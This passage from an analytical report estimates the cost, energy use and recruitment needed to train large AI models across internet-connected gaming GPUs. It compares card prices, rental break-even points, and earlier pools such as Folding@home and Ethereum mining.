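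Training is harder because the pipeline may have to empty before each update. With only 50 batches per update, the same cards take 99 seconds and reach 51% of the ideal speed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that emptying the pipeline and storing activations severely limit the number of cards that can share a model.

*FusionLLM* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compared the cards needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, using the lowest Amazon prices from October 2023. The last column here is the price divided by the rating.

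| Card | Price | Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s | GPU-days to train GPT-3 | Cards to load GPT-3 | Price per TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $37,799 | 756 | 4,807 | 9 | $50 |
| A100 | $6,780 | 312 | 23,308 | 9 | $22 |
| RTX 4090 | $1,699 | 165 | 22,004 | 30 | $10 |
| RTX 4080 | $989 | 97.5 | 37,274 | 44 | $10 |
| RTX 3080 | $679 | 59.5 | 61,079 | 70 | $11 |

At the full speed listed in the table, the A100 needs 11,654 GPU-days, about half as many as the RTX 4090. The stated figure is twice as high because it was calculated at half that speed. At 16 bytes per parameter, training GPT-3 needs 117 RTX 4090s or 280 RTX 3080s, not counting memory for activations. The number of cards given for loading GPT-3 is too low for training because it is based on only 4 bytes per parameter.

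All the GPU-days assume 100% utilisation, which favours gaming cards. At 20% utilisation for the RTX 4090 and 40% for the H100, training GPT-3 takes about nine times as many card-days on the RTX 4090. The H100 in the table cost 22 times as much, so buying enough H100s to do the same work would still have cost about 2.4 times as much. Most of that advantage disappears with the faster SXM version of the H100, which at $24,000 costs 15 times as much as a $1,599 RTX 4090 and does 12 times the work.

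### Prices in late 2026

Gaming cards no longer sell at those prices. NVIDIA announced the RTX 5090 at $1,999 in January 2025. The cheapest one in the United States cost $2,250 in September 2025 and $4,999 in September 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*). That same month, the card disappeared from online retailers, and third-party sellers asked as much as $9,500 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*). It was back in stock by mid-November, starting at $6,599 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*). TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* lists one at $6,499.99, a discount of $100.

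The RTX 4090 is now a second-hand card. Used ones cost at least $3,000, according to УНІАН's *Експерти назвали 6 вживаних відеокарт* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a ranking by XDA-Developers. At $3,000, the card costs $18 per TFLOP/s, against $31 for an RTX 5090 at $6,500. The RTX 5090 at that price provides less compute per dollar than an H100 did at $24,000 in 2023.

AI is the main reason for the rise. Manufacturers are diverting memory chips and other components to data centres, and Tom's Hardware puts the increase in RAM prices at 500% over 12 months. This also makes it expensive to add the main memory that would let a gaming PC's card hold a larger part of the model.

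Older cards now offer the most compute per dollar. A used RTX 3080 sells for about $400, according to УНІАН, or $7 per TFLOP/s. At 20% utilisation, a 10^25 FLOP run would need about 97,000 of them, costing $39 million. But one replica of the 290-billion-parameter model would need 464 cards instead of 193, so each text would pass through a much longer chain of homes.

Prices are also changing quickly. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a 35% rise in graphics card prices over three months. In November, resale prices for the RTX 5090 fell by about 21% in two weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *Is Nvidia RTX 5090 Scalping Bubble Bursting?* (2026). The same article covers a Canadian reseller for holding just over 20 cards, while a 10^25 FLOP run would need about 28,000.

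### The break-even price of a card-hour

An organiser could also rent chips by the hour, so the useful comparison is the price of the same amount of training. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 396 TFLOP/s and takes 7 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP. An RTX 4090 at 20% does 33 TFLOP/s and takes 84 million card-hours. The 4090 is therefore cheaper only if an hour on it costs less than a twelfth of an hour on an H100.

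The replica penalty lowers that limit. Under Epoch AI's naive rule, the 10^25 run takes about 290 million card-hours, and each card-hour has to cost less than about a fortieth as much as an H100-hour.

Epoch AI's 2025 range of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, which may now be too low, gives these limits for an RTX 4090:

| Compute penalty at 8 replicas | Card-hours for 10^25 FLOP | RTX 4090-hours per H100-hour | Break-even price per card-hour |
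|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 million | 12 | 12.5–25 cents |
| 1.26 | 160 million | 23 | 6.5–13 cents |
| 1.5 (Epoch AI) | 290 million | 41 | 3.7–7.3 cents |

An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so at an illustrative household price of 20 cents per kWh, its electricity costs up to 9 cents an hour. Under Epoch AI's rule, that alone would make the pool more expensive than rented H100s, even if every card were free. The pool would break even only where household power costs less than 8 to 16 cents per kWh.

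An owner also has to recover the price of the card. Spread over three years of continuous use, $3,000 comes to 11.4 cents an hour, which brings the total to about 20 cents. Without a replica penalty, this is within the break-even range, so the pool and the H100s would cost about the same. The RTX 5090 costs about 36 cents an hour to own and run, mostly because of its purchase price. That is above its break-even range of 16 to 32 cents without a penalty.

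### Three ways to pay

The organiser can buy the cards, rent them, or rely on people who already own them and pay only for the electricity. The table below assumes $3,000 for an RTX 4090, $6,500 for an RTX 5090, rent of 30 cents per hour and electricity at 20 cents per kWh. The rent covers the owner's costs of 20 cents per hour and leaves 10 cents for marketplace fees, idle time and profit. The columns with a penalty use Epoch AI's rule.

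| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP with penalty | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy RTX 4090s | $105 million | $360 million | $1.05 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Buy RTX 5090s | $180 million | $640 million | $1.8 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Rent RTX 4090s | $25 million | $86 million | $250 million | $1.2 billion |
| Electricity for owned RTX 4090s | $7.6 million | $26 million | $76 million | $350 million |
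| Rent H100s at $1.50–$3 | $11–21 million | | $105–210 million | |

Buying looks especially bad because the run lasts only 100 days and the organiser still has the cards afterwards. Reselling them would recover part of the money, but the amount is hard to predict. If RTX 5090 prices fell by 21%, as they recently did in two weeks, $180 million worth of cards would lose $38 million, which is more than the cost of renting H100s for the whole run.

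The purchase figures also leave out the rest of each computer and any price increase caused by a very large order. Expecting no increase is unrealistic for a card that recently sold out across the United States.

Renting avoids the resale risk. Each extra 10 cents of hourly rent adds $8.4 million to the cost of the 10^25 run before any penalty. A rented pool might also reach higher utilisation, because many cards on rental marketplaces are in servers with better connections than a home, though such a pool would be made up of small data centres as much as gaming PCs. At 31% utilisation, the gaming card would need about eight hours instead of 12 to match one H100-hour, and the break-even rent would rise to between 19 and 39 cents an hour.

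Data traffic could cost more than renting the cards. In the worked example's wide-layer layout, each card's uploads and downloads total about 44 GB per hour. If a host charged one cent per GB, traffic would cost 44 cents an hour, more than the assumed rent for the card. On a home connection, the same traffic would use up a 1 TB monthly allowance in about a day. People with unlimited connections wouldn't pay extra, though their provider might object to 105 TB in 100 days.

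Under this rule, the larger run does ten times as much training but costs about 13 times as much, because its replica penalty is larger. Data-centre chips have the same problem. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses a simulation to show that the cost of training on such chips over the internet rises steeply between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

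### Energy use

The RTX 4090s would use about 38 GWh for 10^25 FLOP if they drew their full 450 watts throughout. The H100s would use 4.9 GWh at 700 watts each, about an eighth as much. With Epoch AI's penalty, the RTX 4090s' total rises to 130 GWh, or 26 times the H100s' energy. RTX 5090s would use about as much energy as RTX 4090s.

These figures cover only the chips. Servers, networking and cooling might double the data centre's total, which would cut the gap without a penalty to about fourfold. The pool's total leaves out the processor, memory and power-supply losses in each home computer. But cards in a pipeline often wait for data, and they draw less than their maximum power while waiting. In winter, the cards' heat can replace some of an owner's heating, while in summer it may add to the cost of air conditioning.

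Data centres also tend to pay less for each kWh. At 5 cents, a cheap industrial rate, the H100s' 4.9 GWh would cost about $250,000, or $500,000 if servers and cooling doubled the energy use. At 20 cents, the pool's owners would pay $7.6 million. Electricity is a minor expense in a frontier training run, perhaps 2% of the cost of developing GPT-4, but it is nearly the whole cost for volunteers who already own their cards.

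### Who pays in a volunteer pool

A volunteer pool can be very cheap for its organisers because the volunteers pay most of the bill. The organisers still need storage, coordinating computers and staff, but each volunteer pays for their own electricity. An RTX 4090 running around the clock for 100 days uses 1,080 kWh, which costs its owner $216 at 20 cents per kWh or $432 at 40 cents.

Lending a card for only eight hours a night cuts the owner's bill to $72 but raises the total, because cards lose hours to catching up. The 10^25 run would then need about 200,000 cards and 72 GWh, at a combined cost of $14 million. That is nearly twice the cost with cards that stay online, and it falls within the price range for renting H100s, before any replica penalty. The volunteers could instead donate about $72 each to rent data-centre chips for the run.

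Owners also give up other uses of the card. At 30 cents an hour, renting out a card for 100 days would earn $720, or $504 after electricity. A volunteer forgoes that $504 and also pays the $216 power bill. The lost income matters less if the card would otherwise sit idle.

### What a paid scheme has to offer

Tang and colleagues list three possible reasons to contribute: money, rights to use the finished model, and environmental considerations. The environmental reason is hard to defend here, since the gaming cards use several times as much energy as H100s for the same training. Reusing existing cards avoids some manufacturing, but it would have to avoid a great deal to make up for the extra electricity.

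Money is the simplest reward, but paying 10 cents an hour would leave an RTX 4090 owner with 1 cent an hour after electricity, or $24 over 100 days. Paying 20 cents an hour, the full cost of owning and running the card, would let the owner break even. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $17 million, or $58 million with Epoch AI's penalty.

Paying contributors in cryptocurrency, as Covenant AI did, can cost the organisers less cash than paying in dollars, but it moves some of the risk to the contributors. They pay for power in ordinary money, and the cryptocurrency they receive can fall in price. Rights in the model carry a similar risk, because they are worth little if the run fails or a better model becomes available for free.

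Designing the payments is also difficult. In *FusionAI*, Tang and colleagues point out that contributors arrive and leave at unpredictable times, so a single auction at the start wouldn't work. The scheme also has to compete with other uses of the card, such as cryptocurrency mining, and withstand people who try to collect payment without doing the work. Checking for such people and paying for spare nodes both cost money. The Covenant run may have had unused work equal to about 44% of the work that went into the model. If an organiser paid for that much unused work at 20 cents an hour, the bill for 10^25 FLOP would rise from $17 million to $24 million, more than the upper estimate for renting H100s.

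## How many cards could be recruited: Folding@home and Ethereum mining

A 10^25 FLOP run needs about 35,000 RTX 4090s for 100 days, or 120,000 with Epoch AI's replica penalty. At least two earlier projects gathered more graphics cards than that. The protein-simulation project Folding@home had about 280,000 at one point in 2020 and paid nothing for them. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that paid people to run calculations until September 2022, had millions, perhaps tens of millions. But the work in both projects was much easier to split among separate computers than training is.

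### A million devices in three months

Folding@home started in 2000 and had about 30,000 active devices at the beginning of 2020. Its *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* reports that over 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks when the project turned to the virus that causes COVID-19. The total passed one million in less than three months (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*).

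Folding@home divides its simulations into small, independent pieces called work units. A volunteer's computer downloads one, works on it alone for tens of minutes to a few days, and sends back the result. If the computer drops out, the project loses only that work unit and can give it to another volunteer.

Folding@home needs very little bandwidth. In April 2020, the whole pool returned about 6 TB of results an hour, according to TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined*. Even if all of that came from 280,000 graphics cards, each uploaded only about 48 kbit/s on average. A card in the worked example's pipeline needs about 39 Mbit/s, about 800 times as much.

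Volunteers have helped train AI in the same way. *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, which builds decentralised training networks, mentions Leela Zero, a Go program that played over ten million games against itself on volunteers' computers between 2017 and 2021. Each game is a separate task, like the answers that INTELLECT-2's nodes generated.

### What the peak speed counts

Folding@home's reported speed peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The project announced about 2.4 × 10^18 on 13 April 2020, in a post that Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* reproduces. Epoch AI multiplies the peak by 100 days and gets about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. That total would be right if the pool could have sustained its peak speed for 100 days and used all of it for useful training arithmetic.

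The reported speed was higher than the pool delivered at any one time. Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, explains that the figure included every device that had returned a work unit in the last 50 days, so it also counted devices whose owners had already left. A user in *Statistics (not the usual...)*, a thread on the project's forum, adds that many machines didn't run around the clock and that some may have been double-counted.

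Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices that took part within a three-day window. They found about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores, and estimated a peak of 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Folding@home's own page had listed 435,563 graphics cards in March 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus*.

Both speeds are also in "x86-equivalent" operations, which is a generous unit. A graphics card can do some calculations in one operation where an ordinary PC processor needs several, and this unit counts the larger number. Zimmerman and colleagues assume that each card does 1.672 trillion operations per second but count them as 3.53 trillion. In *F@H OS Stats*, another forum thread, a user quotes a total of 473,938 TFLOP/s in actual operations and 958,011 in x86-equivalent ones. At that ratio, the peak was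 about 1.2 × 10^18 actual operations per second, the same figure Long gives.

The table shows how much training compute each version of the peak would provide in 100 days. The last column applies the 20% utilisation from the worked example.

| Version of the peak | FLOP/s | 100 days at full speed | 100 days at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-day count, x86-equivalent (Epoch AI) | 2.43 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
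| 50-day count, actual operations | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 3-day count, x86-equivalent | 1.01 × 10^18 | 8.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3-day count, actual operations | 0.5 × 10^18 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 0.9 × 10^24 |

The bottom row is probably too low, because Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately assumed slow cards. They put a GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, at about 5 TFLOP/s. If the 280,000 cards averaged that speed, they could have done 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at 20% utilisation. The 2020 pool could therefore probably have done about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of 10^25 and a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. Even this estimate leaves out the replica penalty and the cards' small memories. A GTX 980 has 4 GB, so one replica of the 290-billion-parameter model would need 1,160 of them.

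Gaming cards have improved since then, so the same number of volunteers could do far more today. At 20% utilisation, 280,000 RTX 4090s would do 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or about 2 × 10^25 after Epoch AI's penalty. With RTX 3080s, the total after the penalty would be about 8 × 10^24. A surge as large as the one in 2020 could therefore reach roughly 10^25 FLOP if almost everyone brought a powerful gaming card, but it would fall well short of 10^26. Folding@home accepted nearly any computer, so its volunteer count doesn't show how many people would lend a powerful gaming card.

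Some of Folding@home's cards probably weren't in gaming PCs. In the thread *Over 2 exaflops!*, a user points out that the number of NVIDIA cards had risen from 220,000 to 423,000 in two weeks. The whole increase was on Linux machines, while the number on Windows was falling. Most gaming PCs run Windows, so a company or cloud provider may have supplied the new cards.

### How quickly the volunteers left

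The surge was short. A participant in *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a 2025 forum thread, recalls that people were enthusiastic for the first month and left when the power bills arrived. Another says that since the decline ended, an independent statistics site has mostly shown 8,000 to 12,000 active users, counting anyone who completes at least one work unit a week. Participation clearly fell a long way, although these numbers aren't directly comparable with the peak of over a million devices because a user can have several.

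A 100-day training run would have to keep its volunteers well past the first month. If a pool lost half its cards every 30 days and nobody replaced them, it would do only as much work in 100 days as the full pool could do in 39. Even if it ran forever, it would do no more than 43 days' worth. The remaining cards would also have to take over the stages that the departing cards had held.

### Ethereum's paid pool

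Ethereum miners competed to add blocks of transactions to a shared record. To win a block, a miner had to find a number that gave a small enough result when put through a fixed function with the block's data. The only way to find one was to guess. The winner received new coins, and anyone could check the winning number almost instantly.

Each guess read about 8 KB from random places in a table that had grown to about 5 GB by September 2022. The table had to fit in the card's memory, and 6 GB was enough. The card generated the table from a small amount of data, so the miner didn't have to download it. A miner needed only a short description of the next block every few seconds and sent back a few dozen bytes after a successful guess, so hundreds of cards could share one ordinary internet connection.

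Since every guess reads 8 KB, a card's memory bandwidth limits its guessing speed. An RX 580, an AMD gaming card from 2017 with 256 GB/s of memory bandwidth, can make about 31 million guesses per second. An RTX 3080, with 760 GB/s, can make about 93 million. Both figures are close to the speeds miners commonly reported.

The Ethereum network is commonly said to have made about 900 trillion guesses per second in the weeks before mining ended. That would take about 10 million RTX 3080s or 29 million RX 580s. The network used a mix of cards, and specialised mining machines did some of the work, so the number of cards could have been below 10 million. Gensyn says "several million" but doesn't show how it got this figure.

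Gensyn also gives a peak power consumption of about 70 TWh a year, which is hard to reconcile with several million cards. That is about 8 GW, or 1,600 watts per card for five million cards and 800 watts per card for 10 million. An RTX 3080 is rated at 320 watts. Either the network had far more cards than Gensyn suggests or it used far less power.

Miners joined for the money. The network paid 2 ether per block and added about 6,500 blocks a day. At about $1,600 per ether, roughly the price when mining ended, that came to $21 million a day, or about $2 a day per RTX 3080, not counting transaction fees. The price had been more than twice as high in late 2021. Even at the lower price, two days of payments would have covered the estimated $25 million cost of renting RTX 4090s for a 10^25 FLOP run. When Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining in September 2022, the payments stopped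 and the cards left the network.

In theory, the miners' cards could have done a very large training run. At 20% utilisation, 29 million RX 580s would do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and 10 million RTX 3080s would do about 10^27. Epoch AI's penalty would cut these totals to about 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. But a replica of the 910-billion-parameter model would need about 1,500 RTX 3080s or 1,800 RX 580s. The worked example's chain of 609 RTX 4090s was already too slow for ordinary training. Many mining computers also had a cheap processor and little main memory, so the optimiser's data would have had to stay on the card.

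Unlike separate homes, a mining farm could hold many consecutive stages of the model and pass activations between them over its own network, so only the first and last of those stages would have to send theirs over the internet. Every card would still need to synchronise with the cards holding the same stage elsewhere, and that traffic would grow with the size of the farm.

### Who has asked to join AI training pools

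Pluralis-8B offers the best measure of demand to join a pool of small cards. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 clients, identified by IP address, that tried to join during the run, and admitted 208 of them at least once. The run had room for only 60 contributors at a time and filled up within two days of the first admission.

The clients sent 3.3 million requests, of which 99.98% failed, but these figures greatly exaggerate the demand because a single client often sent thousands of requests. Only tens of clients were trying on a typical day. The median wait for those that got in was 5.8 hours, while half of those that never got in stopped trying within eight minutes.

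The 208 admitted clients brought 330 nodes. If the other applicants had brought as many on average, the total would have been about 970 cards, though not all at the same time. A 10^25 FLOP run needs 36 times as many, even without a replica penalty. Pluralis' Node0-7.5B, which was easier to join, attracted over 1,700 consumer-grade cards in 2025, a twentieth of the number needed.

These figures don't show how many people a larger run could attract. Pluralis' entry requirements ruled out most gaming PCs, and new applicants kept arriving throughout the run. A bigger and better-known project might draw far more people. But recruiting 35,000 cards would take growth on the scale of Folding@home's in 2020, without the pandemic that motivated people to join then.

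Pools of data-centre chips have more computing power but fewer members. The Covenant-72B run averaged about 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s of useful arithmetic, far below the 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s that Epoch AI gave for Covenant AI's network in December 2025. Avraham and colleagues' figures for Pluralis-8B imply about 10^16 FLOP/s in mid-2026. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days needs 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 19 times the Covenant run's speed and 120 times Pluralis-8B's.

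### Epoch AI's growth forecast

Epoch AI estimates that the compute in the largest internet training runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so the gap has shrunk by a factor of about four each year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up around mid-2031.

But Epoch AI doubts that the pools can grow that much. Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, it estimates that today's largest networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large, which with longer runs would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much training compute. The lower end depends heavily on the speed used as the starting point. Folding@home's reported peak was about 40 times the Covenant run's useful speed, but less than three times the speed Epoch AI gives for Covenant AI's network. Counted in actual operations and at 20% utilisation, that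 peak was only about four times the Covenant run's useful speed.

Epoch AI's conclusion that the current growth rate could last another 3 to 6 years seems to be a mistake. At 20-fold growth a year, compute increases 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years. A period of 3 to 6 years would fit fourfold growth, the rate at which the gap to the frontier has been closing. The correction strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion, since even the most optimistic pool would reach its limit in late 2028. Frontier runs would still be about 20 times as large by then if they kept growing fivefold a year.

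Growth also seems to have slowed. The largest runs in Epoch AI's 2025 review used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so on that trend the largest run would reach about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest completed run known as of April 2026, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Unless a much larger run has finished since then, training over the internet is far behind its earlier trend.

The upper end of the forecast is based on Bitcoin mining. Epoch AI multiplies one mining company's cost of $30 million per unit of mining capacity by the network's 943 units, which gives a total equipment cost of about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

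Bitcoin's machines can't train a model because their chips perform only the one function that Bitcoin mining requires. Bitcoin does show that a network can get thousands of owners to invest billions of dollars when it pays them. But owners who bought new equipment for AI would probably choose data-centre chips, which do the same training for less money than new gaming cards.

Epoch AI also considers idle AI chips. It counts the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, and a 10^25 FLOP run at 40% utilisation needs about 2,900 of them for 100 days, or 0.02% of the total. A pool that could borrow a small share of the idle ones wouldn't need gaming cards.

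### The case for a larger pool

The companies that build these networks expect to recruit enough cards by paying their owners. In 2024, Long conceded that volunteer computing had peaked far below what a single company could buy, but he cited cryptocurrency mining as an example of how large a paid network can grow. Bitcoin used about 17 GW on average in 2022, roughly 70 times the power of the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. He argued that paid pools could therefore become larger than any company's data centres and train the best models.

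Comparing power consumption makes mining look much larger than it is. Epoch AI estimates that all of Bitcoin's equipment is worth about as much as a one-gigawatt AI site, because AI hardware costs far more per watt. Data centres have also grown since Long wrote, and large companies are now building gigawatt sites.

Mining networks also paid people in newly created coins that investors were willing to buy, so they didn't have to sell anything to outside customers. An AI network can do the same for a while. Gensyn suggests giving early contributors especially large rewards and reducing the rewards once the network is big enough, but warns against paying for more computing power than anyone wants to use. In the long run, most of the money would have to come from people who use the models.

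Under Pluralis's plan, customers would have to pay the network to use the model, and contributors could share the income. No participant in its system ever holds the whole model, and the company is working on ways to stop anyone from extracting it. Long also proposes starting with small, specialised models that earn money before the pool is large enough for a frontier run. Both ideas depend on models good enough to compete with the free ones people can already download. Pluralis-8B wasn't meant to be such a model, so its run tested whether people would join but not whether customers would pay.
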